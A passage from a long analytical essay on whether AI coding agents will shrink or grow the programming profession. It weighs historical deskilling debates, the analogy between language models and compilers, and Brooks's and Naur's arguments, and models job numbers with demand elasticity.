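The sociologist Philip Kraft saw these promises as part of a management strategy. His 1977 book *Programmers and Managers* applied to software an argument that Harry Braverman had made about other kinds of work. In this account, managers break skilled work into simple pieces so that lower-paid workers or machines can do it and workers have less control over how it gets done.

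Kraft's main example was structured programming, which builds programs from standard patterns of sequence, choice and repetition. He called it "the software manager's answer to the conveyor belt." He also pointed to libraries of ready-made code, which reduced the amount of new programming, and to teams in which one chief programmer directed the rest. He expected most programmers to carry out other people's designs, and he accused managers of replacing older programmers with younger, cheaper ones, whereas today's worry is about beginners.

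In *A book review* (1978), Edsger Dijkstra complained that Kraft offered almost no evidence. Dijkstra had done much to develop structured programming, so he was hardly a neutral judge. His own explanation was different. He argued that machines had taken over the clerical part of the job and left the harder part, while society kept choosing more ambitious uses for computers, so the profession as a whole needed more intellectual sophistication than before. He accepted that older programmers without much formal training could lose their jobs because the work had become too hard for them.

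Ensmenger and Aspray agree with Kraft about what many managers wanted. They think he mistook the management literature for a description of actual practice, when it described an ideal that companies seldom achieved. Programmers were scarce, average turnover approached 25% a year, and people who disliked rigid controls could leave. Some companies also recognized that the work was creative and tried to balance control with freedom. The evidence is thin on both sides because, as Ensmenger and Aspray acknowledge, historians know very little about the typical programmer's working life.

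A later column, *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, lists failed predictions by Kraft and by Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer who made a similar case. Maintenance never became easy to control, and software grew more complex. The column also cites the disappearance of structured programming as evidence against them. That is less convincing, because structured programming's patterns are now built into nearly every common language.

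Scarcity protected programmers more than any formal barrier did. Ensmenger's book *The Computer Boys Take Over* describes how they sought professional autonomy through qualifications, certificates and associations. Unlike doctors and lawyers, they never gained control over who could enter the field. A tool that ended the shortage of capable programmers would therefore remove much of the bargaining power that kept Kraft's prediction from coming true.

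### Does past growth predict future growth?

Haldar writes that high-level languages, "far from eliminating jobs," led to an explosion in demand for programmers, and sees striking parallels with AI today. But the number of computers also grew rapidly. Paschell and Willis estimated that companies and government agencies had installed about 1,000 large and medium-sized systems by early 1958. By the early 1970s, according to Critchlow and colleagues, there were more than 100,000 computers, many of them small, a roughly hundredfold increase. If "several thousand" programmers in 1958 meant between 3,000 and 7,000, their number grew 25- to 60-fold by 1970. The spread of computers could account for all of that growth even if compilers had reduced the number of programmers each computer needed.

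Ensmenger and Aspray point out that falling hardware prices also made larger programs worthwhile. Personal computers continued this trend, with annual sales rising from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million in 1990. Some of the early demand for programmers came from the military. The System Development Corporation, which wrote the software for the US air defense network SAGE, trained 7,000 programmers and analysts between 1956 and 1961.

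Critchlow and colleagues listed five main reasons to expect more computer jobs in the 1970s, including more machines, more organizations using them and new uses. They treated easier programming as a reason for slower growth, but they may have underestimated how many jobs it would add, since many new uses were affordable only because software had become cheaper to write. The size of that effect depends on how much more software people buy when its price falls, which job counts alone don't measure.

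There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be, because compilers, terminals, fourth-generation languages and modern editors overlapped during one long expansion of computing. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an unbroken pattern will continue as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n cases. By that rule, growth after the next tool would be 86% likely given five independent cases, but only 67% likely given one. The formula also applies only if the next tool is the same kind of thing as the earlier ones, which is the point on which the two views differ.

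Past job growth did not predict what happened to keypunch operators. As computers spread, their number rose for nearly twenty years, but after 1970 it fell because new terminals took over their whole task. Compilers had taken over only part of the programmers' task, since Fortran and the languages and editors that followed it still left people to choose the method, find out what users wanted and maintain the result.

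As code became several times cheaper to produce, the number of programmers rose, so making code much cheaper does not necessarily reduce their number. Predicting that jobs will grow again also requires assuming that AI, like earlier tools, will leave most of the work to people.

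## Is a language model like a compiler?

Programming jobs multiplied after compilers arrived, and people who expect the same from AI often argue that a language model is a kind of compiler. In the simplest version of the argument, from Haldar's *LLMs are compilers*, a compiler translates a high-level language into machine code, and a language model translates English into a high-level language.

The argument for the comparison is that compilers let people state what they wanted without specifying as many details of the machine, and language models take this a step further. The effect on the profession should therefore be similar, with resistance at first and then more programmers, who spend more of their time on analysis and design.

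Nobody disputes the first premise. To support the second, Haldar cited early results. Copilot solved half of a set of introductory programming problems from their descriptions alone, and 60% of the rest once someone reworded the descriptions, for a total of 80%. Parsel, a research system, turned four lines of indented English into 114 lines of Python.

The conclusion follows only if language models share the features of compilers that mattered to the profession. One of these was that programmers could stop reading the output. Dash remembers older colleagues who at first checked the assembly code that compilers produced, then learned to trust the compilers and stopped. Dash describes an AI equivalent in which teams would write the specification, supply the context and run the tests, but nobody would inspect the code. Whether that would be sensible depends on why it was sensible to stop checking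 the output of compilers.

### What a compiler guarantees

A programming language's written definition specifies what each valid statement does. A compiler must produce machine instructions that follow that definition, although it can usually choose among many that do. It also produces the same output each time it is given the same program, version and settings.

A programmer can therefore read the source code, the text people write, and know what the computer will do. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, uses the programmer Kevlin Henney's phrase "repository of determinism" for this layer, where people look to find out exactly what a program does. Programmers once had to look at binary digits, then at assembly language, and now they look at C or Python. If a program misbehaves today, its author is much more likely to have misunderstood the language than to have found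 a fault in the compiler.

The defined meaning of a program matters more than the compiler giving the same output every time, which is what people usually stress. Two compilers, or two versions of the same compiler, will turn one C program into different machine instructions. Hardly anyone minds, because the instructions must always do what the C standard requires. The standard leaves some things open, such as the order in which a program works out the values it passes to a function, but it lists these gaps, and careful programmers avoid code that depends on them.

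### Removing duplicate customers

Suppose a shop manager asks for a program that will "remove duplicate customers" from this list.

| Record | Name | Email | Town | Last order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Petrov | ana@example.com | Leeds | 2021 |
| 2 | Ana Petrov | Ana@example.com | York | 2025 |
| 3 | Ana Petrov | apetrov@example.org | Hull | 2024 |
| 4 | Ivo Petrov | ana@example.com | Leeds | 2023 |

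If customers with the same name are duplicates, records 1, 2 and 3 are one person and two customers remain. If customers with exactly the same email are duplicates, only records 1 and 4 match, which merges Ana with someone who probably shares her account. Ignoring capital letters adds record 2 to that pair. Requiring both name and email to match, ignoring capitals, leaves three customers.

The program also needs a rule for which record to keep. Keeping the oldest leaves Ana's address in Leeds, though she seems to have moved to York. The program could instead keep the record with the latest order, or combine the details. Four ways of matching records and three ways of handling the duplicates give twelve different programs, each of which removes duplicate customers.

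A compiler never makes choices of this kind, because it accepts only programs in which the programmer has already made them. In SQL, the standard language for databases, a programmer who wants to list distinct customers has to name the columns to compare. If the programmer names the wrong ones, a colleague can find the mistake in the code. A language model will accept the manager's request as it stands and return a working program that uses one of the twelve rules. A manager who doesn't read code might not discover which rule it uses until a parcel goes to the wrong address.

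A good agent might ask which customers count as duplicates, or check how the shop's other software identifies a customer. This addresses the problem as a capable colleague would, but no compiler does it. In CACM's *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, the engineer Siddhartha Rai makes a similar point about sorting. A model can easily write a textbook sorting program, but a useful one depends on which records to sort, by what, where they come from and how the result should look. That information is often scattered across documents or known only to the people who designed the system. Rai still accepts the compiler analogy, and expects AI to raise the level at which programmers work.

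### Does it matter that the output varies?

Martin Fowler, chief scientist at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, believes language models will change software development as much as the first high-level languages did. But duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* quotes him on a difference. Fowler could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get "the exact same bugs," while a model may respond to the same prompt differently each time, so storing the prompt does not store the program. He credits a colleague with describing this as "moving sideways into non-determinism" while also moving up a level.

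Lowering a model's temperature setting reduces the variation in its output. Loukides points out that this helps only while the prompt and the model stay the same. Developers change their prompts all the time, and suppliers replace their models.

In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computers clear unused memory at unpredictable moments and run parallel tasks in varying order. Haldar argues that developers can handle a model's variation with clear specifications, tests and feedback. Some of these examples only weakly support the claim, because the timing of memory clearing can change a program's speed, but the language still determines its result. Haldar's closest parallel is an outside library that changes in an update, which does break programs.

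Still, repeated attempts can make up for a model's errors when a reliable check can pick out the right attempt. If a model gets a task right 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.8%. But attempts by the same model are not really independent. If the wording of a request wrongly suggests matching customers by email, all three programs may do so.

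Fowler's advice is close to Haldar's. In an interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, *How AI will change software engineering*, he compares software with structural engineering, where designers leave a margin because wood and concrete vary. He expects some noticeable crashes, especially in security, among teams that leave too little margin. It is hard to say what a margin would be in software, because one wrong condition may make a program fail completely, and there is no obvious counterpart to making a beam thicker than the calculations require. Extra tests and limits on how much damage a program can do are probably the nearest equivalents.

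Variation in a model's output matters less in practice than in the argument, because developers normally keep the generated code, and saved code does the same thing each time it runs. Keeping the output is itself a departure from how compilers are used. Fortran programmers kept the source and could throw the machine code away, whereas people who work with agents mostly keep the code and lose the conversation that produced it. The analogy would fit better if teams kept the specification and regenerated the program whenever they needed it, as Dash envisages.

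Early compilers were unreliable too. Loukides recalls that they had bugs, that each manufacturer's version had its own quirks, and that assembly language remained the "court of last resort" for working out why a program failed. So the faults of today's models don't refute the analogy, and Haldar expects models to become as dependable as compilers eventually. But a compiler bug was a departure from what the language meant, and someone could reproduce it, report it and get it fixed for everybody. No standard defines "duplicate customers," and although better models will guess correctly more often, the manager may not have decided what counts as a duplicate.

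### Programming in ordinary language

Dijkstra's essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, from the late 1970s, attacked the idea of instructing computers in English or Dutch. Advocates of the idea assumed that formal notation made programming hard, so a machine that understood ordinary language would make it easier. Dijkstra answered that the choice of interface affects the total amount of work as well as how it is divided between person and machine, because communicating across the interface is itself work. A badly chosen interface can increase the work on both sides.

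Dijkstra thought formal notation was a privilege, because a few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that people write in ordinary language without noticing. He argued that Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that the symbols of Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz later let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. He guessed that if computers had accepted only ordinary language from the start, computer science would have consisted mainly of working out how to get from there to a formal system.

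Dijkstra also suspected that such machines would be as hard to build as to use. They took decades to build, but they now exist, and people who cannot program get working software from them. His suspicion that they would be hard to use has held up better. classy.dk's *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written* describes a software library that Drew Breunig published without code, as 500 lines of specification and 500 lines of tests. The AI model Claude implemented it in 250 lines of Python, so saying precisely in English what the library should do took twice as many lines as the program. This is one small example, and hand-written code would also have needed tests and some explanation.

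Tests are the best reply to Dijkstra, because they are formal. A test could require that the list above produce records 2, 3 and 4, and any program would either pass or fail. The most impressive cases are copies of existing software. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) describes hearing at a developers' retreat about a group that had built a working imitation of GNU COBOL, a well-known compiler, in three days and 70,000 lines of Rust. The original program fully determined what the new one should do, so the model was working much like a compiler.

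New software usually has no original to copy. *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) gives the example of a program that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. The program must return a score, a decision and a list of reasons, which a computer can check. Its logic must also follow best practice, and its reasons must be "non-speculative and non-accusatory," but no test settles whether a sentence is accusatory. An agent can write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood the request, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding and the program will pass them.

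Some requirements don't exist until somebody tries to write the program. In *Conversation* (Joshi and Fowler, 2025), Unmesh Joshi, an engineer at Thoughtworks, calls the first specification "at best a hypothesis," because design decisions often take shape during coding. *Context Before Code* (2026), an account of building two systems with AI, fits this view. It reports that vague prompts often produced code that was correct in itself but left out parts of the structure the system needed. With the tools, the developers spent less effort on routine code and more on setting constraints and checking results.

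### Agents do more than translate

A compiler reports an error and stops, while an agent tries to fix it and can also write tests and propose a design. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (2025) argues that models also help work out the requirements, by pointing out ambiguities and suggesting solutions beyond the developer's own technical knowledge. This range of work is a bigger problem for the analogy than variable output. Because agents take over part of several stages at once, programmers may not be able to move the time they save into those stages, as they did after Fortran.

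Joshi and Fowler divide programming into finding the right building blocks for a problem, such as a clear idea of what a customer record is, and applying those blocks once they are stable. They would give the second activity to a model and keep control of the first, using the model there only to suggest alternatives. Their advice is about how to work well and doesn't show that a model couldn't do the first activity too.

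Compilers also improved slowly enough for programmers to adapt over a career, while models have changed within months. Loukides argued in January 2024 that a model had to work on one source file at a time, because even the largest could not take in an entire system. Interactive agents were editing several files at once by early 2025. Haldar's early evidence was a program of 114 lines, and the imitation of GNU COBOL is about 600 times as long. Objections based on what models get wrong have quickly become outdated, but those based on what a request leaves out, which don't depend on the model, have held up much better.

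Compilers could also take over only a limited part of programming. Once compiled programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones, a better compiler could save the programmer little more work. No comparable limit is known for language models.

### The hard part of building software

*No Silver Bullet*, the 1986 essay with the fivefold estimate for high-level languages, makes the best-known argument that there are limits to how much tools can help. In it, Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essence is a set of interlocking concepts, such as the data, the relationships among them and the methods for processing them. The accidental difficulties are those of expressing these concepts for a particular machine, and high-level languages, time-sharing and programming environments had all reduced them.

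Brooks concluded that no single development would improve productivity tenfold within a decade. If accidental work is a fraction *a* of the total, a tool that eliminates all of it raises productivity by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain requires *a* to be nine-tenths. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time. If so, *a* is below one-half, and even a perfect coding tool would less than double productivity.

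Brooks was not impressed by AI. The hard thing about software, he wrote, is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it." He also doubted that computers would generate programs from a statement of the problem. This approach had worked for sorting and for some equations, where a few numbers describe the problem and explicit rules select the method, but he found it hard even to imagine how to extend it to ordinary software. Language models have since extended it by accepting descriptions of ordinary problems and choosing the method without explicit rules.

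Language models also do some of what Brooks called the essence of programming, which is specifying, designing and testing the concepts. His strongest remaining point is about deciding precisely what to build, which he considered the hardest part. Brooks argued that clients don't know what they want in enough detail, and cannot know before they have tried some versions. He therefore recommended rapid prototypes, rough versions that a client can try, as one of the few techniques that address the essence.

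Agents make prototypes very quick and easy to build. The shop manager could try matching customers by name, notice that a real customer had disappeared, and ask for a different rule a minute later. By Brooks's reasoning, AI can therefore help with the essential part in a way that compilers could not. But Brooks also observed that much of the complexity in software is arbitrary, because programs must conform to the rules and habits of many human institutions. If the shop treats married couples as one customer and nobody has written that down, an agent can find out only by asking.

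Defenders of the continuity view often argue that deciding what to build will stay hard, so programmers will keep doing it. Brooks's argument supports only the first claim. A manager can judge better than a programmer what counts as a duplicate customer, and used to need the programmer partly because the answer had to be written in code. Brooks expected the most powerful contribution of expert systems, the rule-based AI of the 1980s, to be giving inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones.

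### Knowledge that is not in the code

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur offered a different reason why programmers are hard to replace. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers acquire, which he called a theory, rather than the code. Someone with the theory of a program can explain how it relates to the world, justify each part of it, and see how best to change it when new demands arise.

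One of Naur's examples is a compiler. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B had the full code, the documentation and personal advice from group A, but in several of its main proposals it ignored features that the documentation discussed at length and added patches that would have spoiled the design. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

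Naur considered a program dead once the team that held its theory broke up, even if computers still ran it. He thought reviving it from documentation alone was "strictly impossible." He also thought programmers should have permanent positions and a status like that of lawyers and engineers.

An agent that starts a task by reading the files is in group B's position, but without the advice group B had. If no person has read the code either, nobody has ever held its theory. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) names this problem and describes developers who accept code because it looks plausible, not because they worked it out. It proposes ways to test the idea but has no results yet. Many people already work like this. Karpathy calls building software without looking at the code "vibe coding," and Fowler (2026), in *Sensible Default*, thinks it is best for disposable programs with a limited audience.

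Naur's argument is weaker against language models than against the rule-based automation of the 1980s. He held that a programmer's theory of a program cannot be written down because it depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and rules can't capture such resemblances, any more than they can capture the similarity of faces or tunes. But computers now recognize faces by learning from examples, and language models learn in the same general way. His argument still applies to reasons that nobody recorded, since a model has no access to them.

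Naur advised teams that inherit a dead program to discard it and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than reviving it. Agents also make this remedy more practical by reducing the work of starting again, but a team that lets an agent do all the work will have no more theory of the program than before.

Compilers never raised this question, because a Fortran programmer still had to work out the solution and learned the program by writing it. Joshi says that people who only review generated code miss the deep thinking that coding involves. Some experienced developers report the opposite. Willison (2026) quotes Matt Webb, who says he looks at code less than ever and thinks about architecture more than ever. But Webb already knew how to program, and a beginner who skips the code may lack that understanding. Teams may also lose it as they grow. In *Recent Changes*, Fowler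 (2026) quotes his colleague Chris Ford, who finds that one enthusiastic team can make almost anything work with agents because its members share a mental model. Ford adds that two hundred people cannot work that way.

### Who writes the specification?

At a conference in 2025, Sean Grove of OpenAI claimed that whoever writes the specification is now the programmer. In *An Abstraction Is Worth a Thousand Vibes*, Steghöfer and Borg (2026) ask what is lost if AI goes straight from the specification to code. As the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger summarizes their argument, engineers turn requirements into an architecture, divide it into components and only then write code, and at each layer they find mistakes in the one before. Borg recommends that AI tools read and modify these layers instead of skipping them. This supports having the layers but leaves open whether people or agents should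 create them. Wladawsky-Berger calls the ability to create them "fundamentally human" but offers no evidence.

Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University makes a more detailed case for human skill in a column with Michael Hilton and George Fairbanks, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes in *AI Tools Makes Design Skills More Important than Ever*. They argue that a person supervising AI has to specify what is wanted, check whether the code does it, judge the code's quality, repair it, and decide whether the specification described what the person intended. They compare a developer who lacks these skills to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who could start the magic but not control it.

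The list includes two kinds of work. Checking, judging and repairing code matter because generated code is often wrong or poor, according to the column, and they should take less time as models improve. Saying what a program should do, and noticing when that was the wrong goal, would be necessary even with a perfect tool. Shaw and her colleagues propose teaching students to read and criticize excellent programs before writing their own, which would prepare them for both kinds of work.

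In *Toward Design and Architecture-Level Intelligence*, Staron and Abrahao (2026) also expect engineers to spend more time on design. Even if they are right, the profession could shrink if one engineer with several agents can design and deliver what used to take a team.

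## Why cheaper code could mean more programmers or fewer

If one engineer with several agents can deliver what used to take a team, the rest of the team may still have work, because customers may want far more software once it costs less. The price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

### The arithmetic of demand

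Suppose AI multiplies each developer's output by *g* and the price of software falls to 1/*g* of its old level. If the price elasticity of demand for software is *e*, customers buy *g*^*e* times as much of it. Each piece takes 1/*g* as much work, so the number of jobs changes by a factor of *g*^(*e* − 1). Jobs grow if *e* is above one and shrink if it is below one.

If the output of 100 developers rises by 30% and the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 48% more software, which takes 114 developers to produce. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 14% more, and 88 developers are enough. A larger gain in output magnifies the effect in either direction. If output doubles, it takes 141 developers in the first case and 71 in the second.

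The economist James Bessen derived this relationship for a competitive industry. When demand is elastic, faster technical change creates jobs faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) points out that this contradicts the common belief that faster change is more likely to destroy jobs.

The formula holds only if wages and customers' incomes stay the same, the elasticity doesn't change as the price falls, and people still do some of the work on every piece of software. It also requires that sellers pass the whole saving on to customers and that developers' pay is the only cost. But the price of software also covers sales, support, computers and profit. If developers' pay makes up half the price and the other half doesn't change, a 30% gain in output lowers the price by 12% instead of 23%. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 20% more software, which takes 92 developers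 to produce for every 100 employed before. In this case jobs grow only if the elasticity is above about 2.1.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen used the formula to explain why employment in some American industries rose for decades and then collapsed. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Steel and car making also added jobs for decades while productivity grew quickly. In 1958 American mills weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers, and the steel industry over 500,000. By 2011 those numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000. Imports explain some of the later losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

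| Industry | Early elasticity of demand | Late elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation is that people put a product to many uses, some worth more to them than others. When cloth is expensive, a family buys only enough for one set of clothes per person. As cloth gets cheaper, the family buys a second set for each person, and eventually curtains. Each price cut adds new uses until the family has most of the cloth it wants, and after that it buys little more when the price falls further.

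Bessen calls the elasticities very rough estimates. He also assumed a pattern of values under which elasticity always declines as the price falls, so he could use the data to estimate when demand for cloth became inelastic, but not to test whether it had to become inelastic. Demand for software may follow a different path because new kinds of software keep appearing, while one person can wear only so many shirts.

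Narayanan and Kapoor believe demand for software is still elastic, and they contrast it with demand for food. Farm employment collapsed when machines arrived because people eat a fairly fixed number of calories. The amount of software, however, has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on something like a hundred million lines of code. People now use AI to make small one-off programs that were never worth the cost before.

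Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate the elasticity of demand for software, and past growth can't be used to estimate it because computers became far cheaper at the same time. The elasticity probably varies between kinds of software. In a footnote, they mention that when AI helped developers make more mobile apps, people did not spend more time using them. Consumer apps compete for limited attention, but Narayanan and Kapoor see much more room for growth in business software, where companies still do many things by hand.

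### Helping with a task or doing it

The formula treats AI as something that makes a developer more productive. That describes an autocomplete tool, and also an agent that completes a task alone, as long as the developer has other tasks left. By Brooks's formula, agents that take over a fraction *a* of the work at negligible cost multiply output per developer by 1/(1 − *a*). The table shows what would happen to 100 jobs if the elasticity stayed at 1.5.

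| Share of the work that agents do | Output per developer | Jobs, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.5 times | 122 |
| Half | 2 times | 141 |
| 90% | 10 times | 316 |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000 |
| All of it | No developer needed | 0 |

No actual industry would reach 1,000, because demand would become less elastic long before software was a hundred times cheaper. But the jump from the fourth row to the fifth is real. As Bessen puts it, once machines replace people completely, demand stops affecting employment. Growing employment is therefore weak evidence that an occupation is safe, as it was for keypunch operators.

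Automation has very rarely eliminated whole occupations. Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 census with those of 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. He expected AI to keep automating parts of jobs, but limited that forecast to ten or twenty years because markets might become saturated and later AI might replace whole occupations. He made the forecast before language models could write useful programs.

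### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Partial automation also affects who can do a job and what it pays. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two clerical jobs that both consisted largely of routine work a computer could do. It reports that between 1980 and 2018 the number of accounting clerks in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

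Software took over accounting clerks' easy tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them the problems that took training to solve. Fewer people qualified for the remaining work, and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the expert work, such as working out prices and keeping track of stock. That left counting and shelving, which almost anyone could do, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

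Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and judged how much expertise each task needed by how rare and specialized the words in its description were. Occupations that lost their easier tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers, while those that lost their expert tasks tended to do the opposite. Another possible reason the number of accounting clerks fell is that demand for their work became saturated. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that demand is elastic, but they acknowledge in a footnote that saturation is plausible.

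In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to affect the pay of senior engineers and beginners in opposite ways. They argue that looking up syntax, routine debugging and writing standard code are among a senior engineer's easier tasks, so automating them should leave more time for design and raise senior pay. For a beginner, writing working code is the expert task, and AI now does it faster and more cheaply. Autor and Thompson predict that beginners will earn less and may grow in number, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill enter the field.

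The prediction of more beginners depends on employers still having work for them. In the model, people must do whatever tasks the machine leaves. Inventory clerks still had shelves to fill, but if a junior developer's job consisted of small, clearly described coding tasks, a senior colleague may be able to hand all of them to an agent. Autor and Thompson recognize that beginners need somewhere to learn, and expect apprenticeships or something like medical residencies to appear if companies stop providing the experience.

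Autor and Thompson also doubt that working alongside AI will always last. In chess and Go, teams of a human and a machine were briefly stronger than either alone, until the machines improved so much that the human added nothing. They leave open which occupations will go the same way.

### Decide, execute, deliver

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that writing code is only part of software development. They divide the work into three layers called "decide" (framing the problem, planning, and specifying what to build), "execute" (design and implementation), and "deliver" (which includes testing, integration and maintenance). A developer may switch among them many times in a day. They cite a 2019 review in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study, and the finding by Demirer and colleagues that agents increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases.

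In a talk covered by Fortune (2026), Narayanan estimated that the execute layer has always been only about a third of the job. If so, making it instant and free would raise output per developer by 50%. By the formula, the number of jobs would then rise by 22% with an elasticity of 1.5, or fall by 18% with an elasticity of 0.5. Narayanan thinks the other two layers are growing because cheap code makes it easier to start projects, and that growth would reduce the gain in output.

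They expect the two outer layers, decisions and delivery, to survive better models for different reasons. They accept that AI will make more and more of the decisions. But once every company can get a decision from AI, that decision no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. They expect this to continue indefinitely because software keeps getting more complex. They expect delivery to survive because of accountability. Shipping important code that nobody understands would be ruinous with today's unreliable AI, and even if AI became reliable, society could use liability law, regulation and professional norms to keep people responsible. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

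The argument about decisions holds only if people will always be better than AI at the next level up. That has been true so far, but the argument was supposed to avoid relying on claims about what models can do. Accountability is a stronger reason to keep people involved, because a company can't sue an agent or meaningfully fire it. But it takes fewer people to answer for a system than to build one. A crane lifts what would otherwise take a large crew, so the comparison suggests many jobs only if there is a great deal more to build.

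They also reject the idea that lawyers and accountants will write their own software. Earlier hopes of this kind failed, they say, because the obstacle is judgment, not syntax. They concede that the distinction may be partly a matter of words, since the new work will require software skills, AI skills and knowledge of a particular field, and today's engineers may not be the best at it.

Their essay's title says that AI "won't" replace software engineers. A month later, Narayanan (2026) added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the general framework behind the essay "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," such as AI systems that improve themselves.

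### If agents take over the rest

Laurie Voss co-founded npm, which distributes shared JavaScript code, and now works for Arize, whose business is evaluating AI systems. He expects agents to take over nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor put in the deliver layer, but still expects demand for developers to grow. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Voss (2026) says the cost of writing code has already collapsed. He thinks the cost of reviewing and maintaining code will collapse soon, followed by that of releasing software and scaling it up for more users. He argues that agents do these tasks badly now but that nothing about the work itself prevents them from learning.

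His evidence is how quickly AI has improved at fixing bugs. On tests that use bugs from real projects, the best models went from fixing about 50% to about 95% in two years, and by September 2026 they fixed around 59% on harder versions. These tests include a way to check the repair, which many maintenance requests lack.

Voss lists three kinds of work as "possibly safe": deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and making software pleasant to use. He is least sure about making software pleasant to use. He has an interest in the survival of defining what counts as good, because his employer's business depends on it. In an interview with Bronsdon (2026) in *AI Codes*, he gives the example of a bakery owner who knows how to make croissants but has no interest in making software. Somebody has to turn the owner's needs into requirements, and cheap code makes this worth doing for much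 smaller markets. Voss sees this as the return of the systems analyst.

This forecast depends on enormous demand for software, and Voss assumes that demand will be practically infinite for the next ten years. His best evidence is the bad software on the websites of dentists, schools and government departments, which costs too much to improve. Unmet need of this kind made demand for cloth elastic in 1810. Developers' high pay, which he also cites as a sign that demand isn't limited, shows only that they are scarce at present.

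In March 2025, Voss predicted that AI would create vastly more developers. He revised that forecast a year later, reporting that start-ups built around AI had teams 40% smaller and six times the revenue per employee, and that the wave of new jobs "hasn't materialized so far." Start-ups that attract money during an AI boom are not typical employers, but Voss had the most reason to expect new jobs to appear early there.

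In *I don't know if my job will still exist in ten years*, the senior software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues against optimists who cite the Jevons effect, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient engines increased the use of coal. Goedecke accepts that there may be far more software but doubts that this will help him. Some engineers expect to be employed cleaning up code that agents wrote, but he asks why a company would hire people for that when agents can fix and tidy code as well as they can write it.

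The Jevons effect would save developers' jobs, he argues, only if AI stopped improving once it could write a lot of code but not maintain it. His own experience suggests it won't, though he finds the idea plausible at first sight because maintaining code is harder than writing it. For about a year, he asked an agent almost every question he had about a codebase while also looking for the answer himself. In that time, the agents went from hopeless to usually faster than he was, and sometimes more insightful. He thinks they could take his job without any new abilities if their existing ones became more reliable.

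So Goedecke could accept any elasticity, because he disputes the assumption that more software requires more hours of developers' work. Without that assumption, the formula doesn't apply. His evidence is one engineer's experience, mostly of answering questions about code, which is a smaller job than being responsible for the code. He hopes he is wrong, and he says little about who would decide what to build.

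He also expects companies to misjudge when to stop hiring. If they keep hiring after agents could do the work, engineers will keep their jobs longer as supervisors. If they stop too early, they will run short of experienced people, and those who remain will be in great demand until the models catch up. In either case, a few years of employment figures would be a poor guide to the outcome.

### Facts that would decide between them

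The number of developers equals total spending on software, times the share that goes to developers, divided by their average pay. This holds whatever AI can do, and it separates the two disputes. If demand is elastic, total spending will rise as software gets cheaper. If Goedecke is right, developers' share will shrink as money goes to AI suppliers instead, possibly faster than total spending grows.

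Measuring the hours people spend on each release would test the claim about layers more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that the time spent specifying, checking and maintaining software will stay about the same, or increase, through several generations of better models. Voss and Goedecke expect checking and maintenance time to fall, as coding time did. The measurements would have to compare similar software, because halving the time spent on a trivial release shows nothing about a difficult one. They should also include repairs made months later, since careless checking would otherwise look like progress.

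Changes in pay would help identify the cause of any change in jobs. If customers want less of developers' work, pay and employment should fall together. Autor and Thompson expect pay to rise and employment to fall if AI takes over the easy tasks, and pay to fall and employment to rise if it takes over the expert ones. They think AI does both within software development, so averages for the whole occupation could hide the effect. Researchers would need separate figures for beginners and experienced developers.

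Voss's forecast also depends on who makes the bakery's software. For the forecast to hold, small businesses that never employed a developer would have to start paying for custom software, and pay a person to work out what they need. If the owner can describe the problem to an agent and get a program that is good enough, there will be more software but no new job. If such programs regularly fail in ways the owner can't diagnose, Narayanan and Kapoor's bet on professional judgment will look much more plausible.

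## Randomized trials of AI assistants, and who gained

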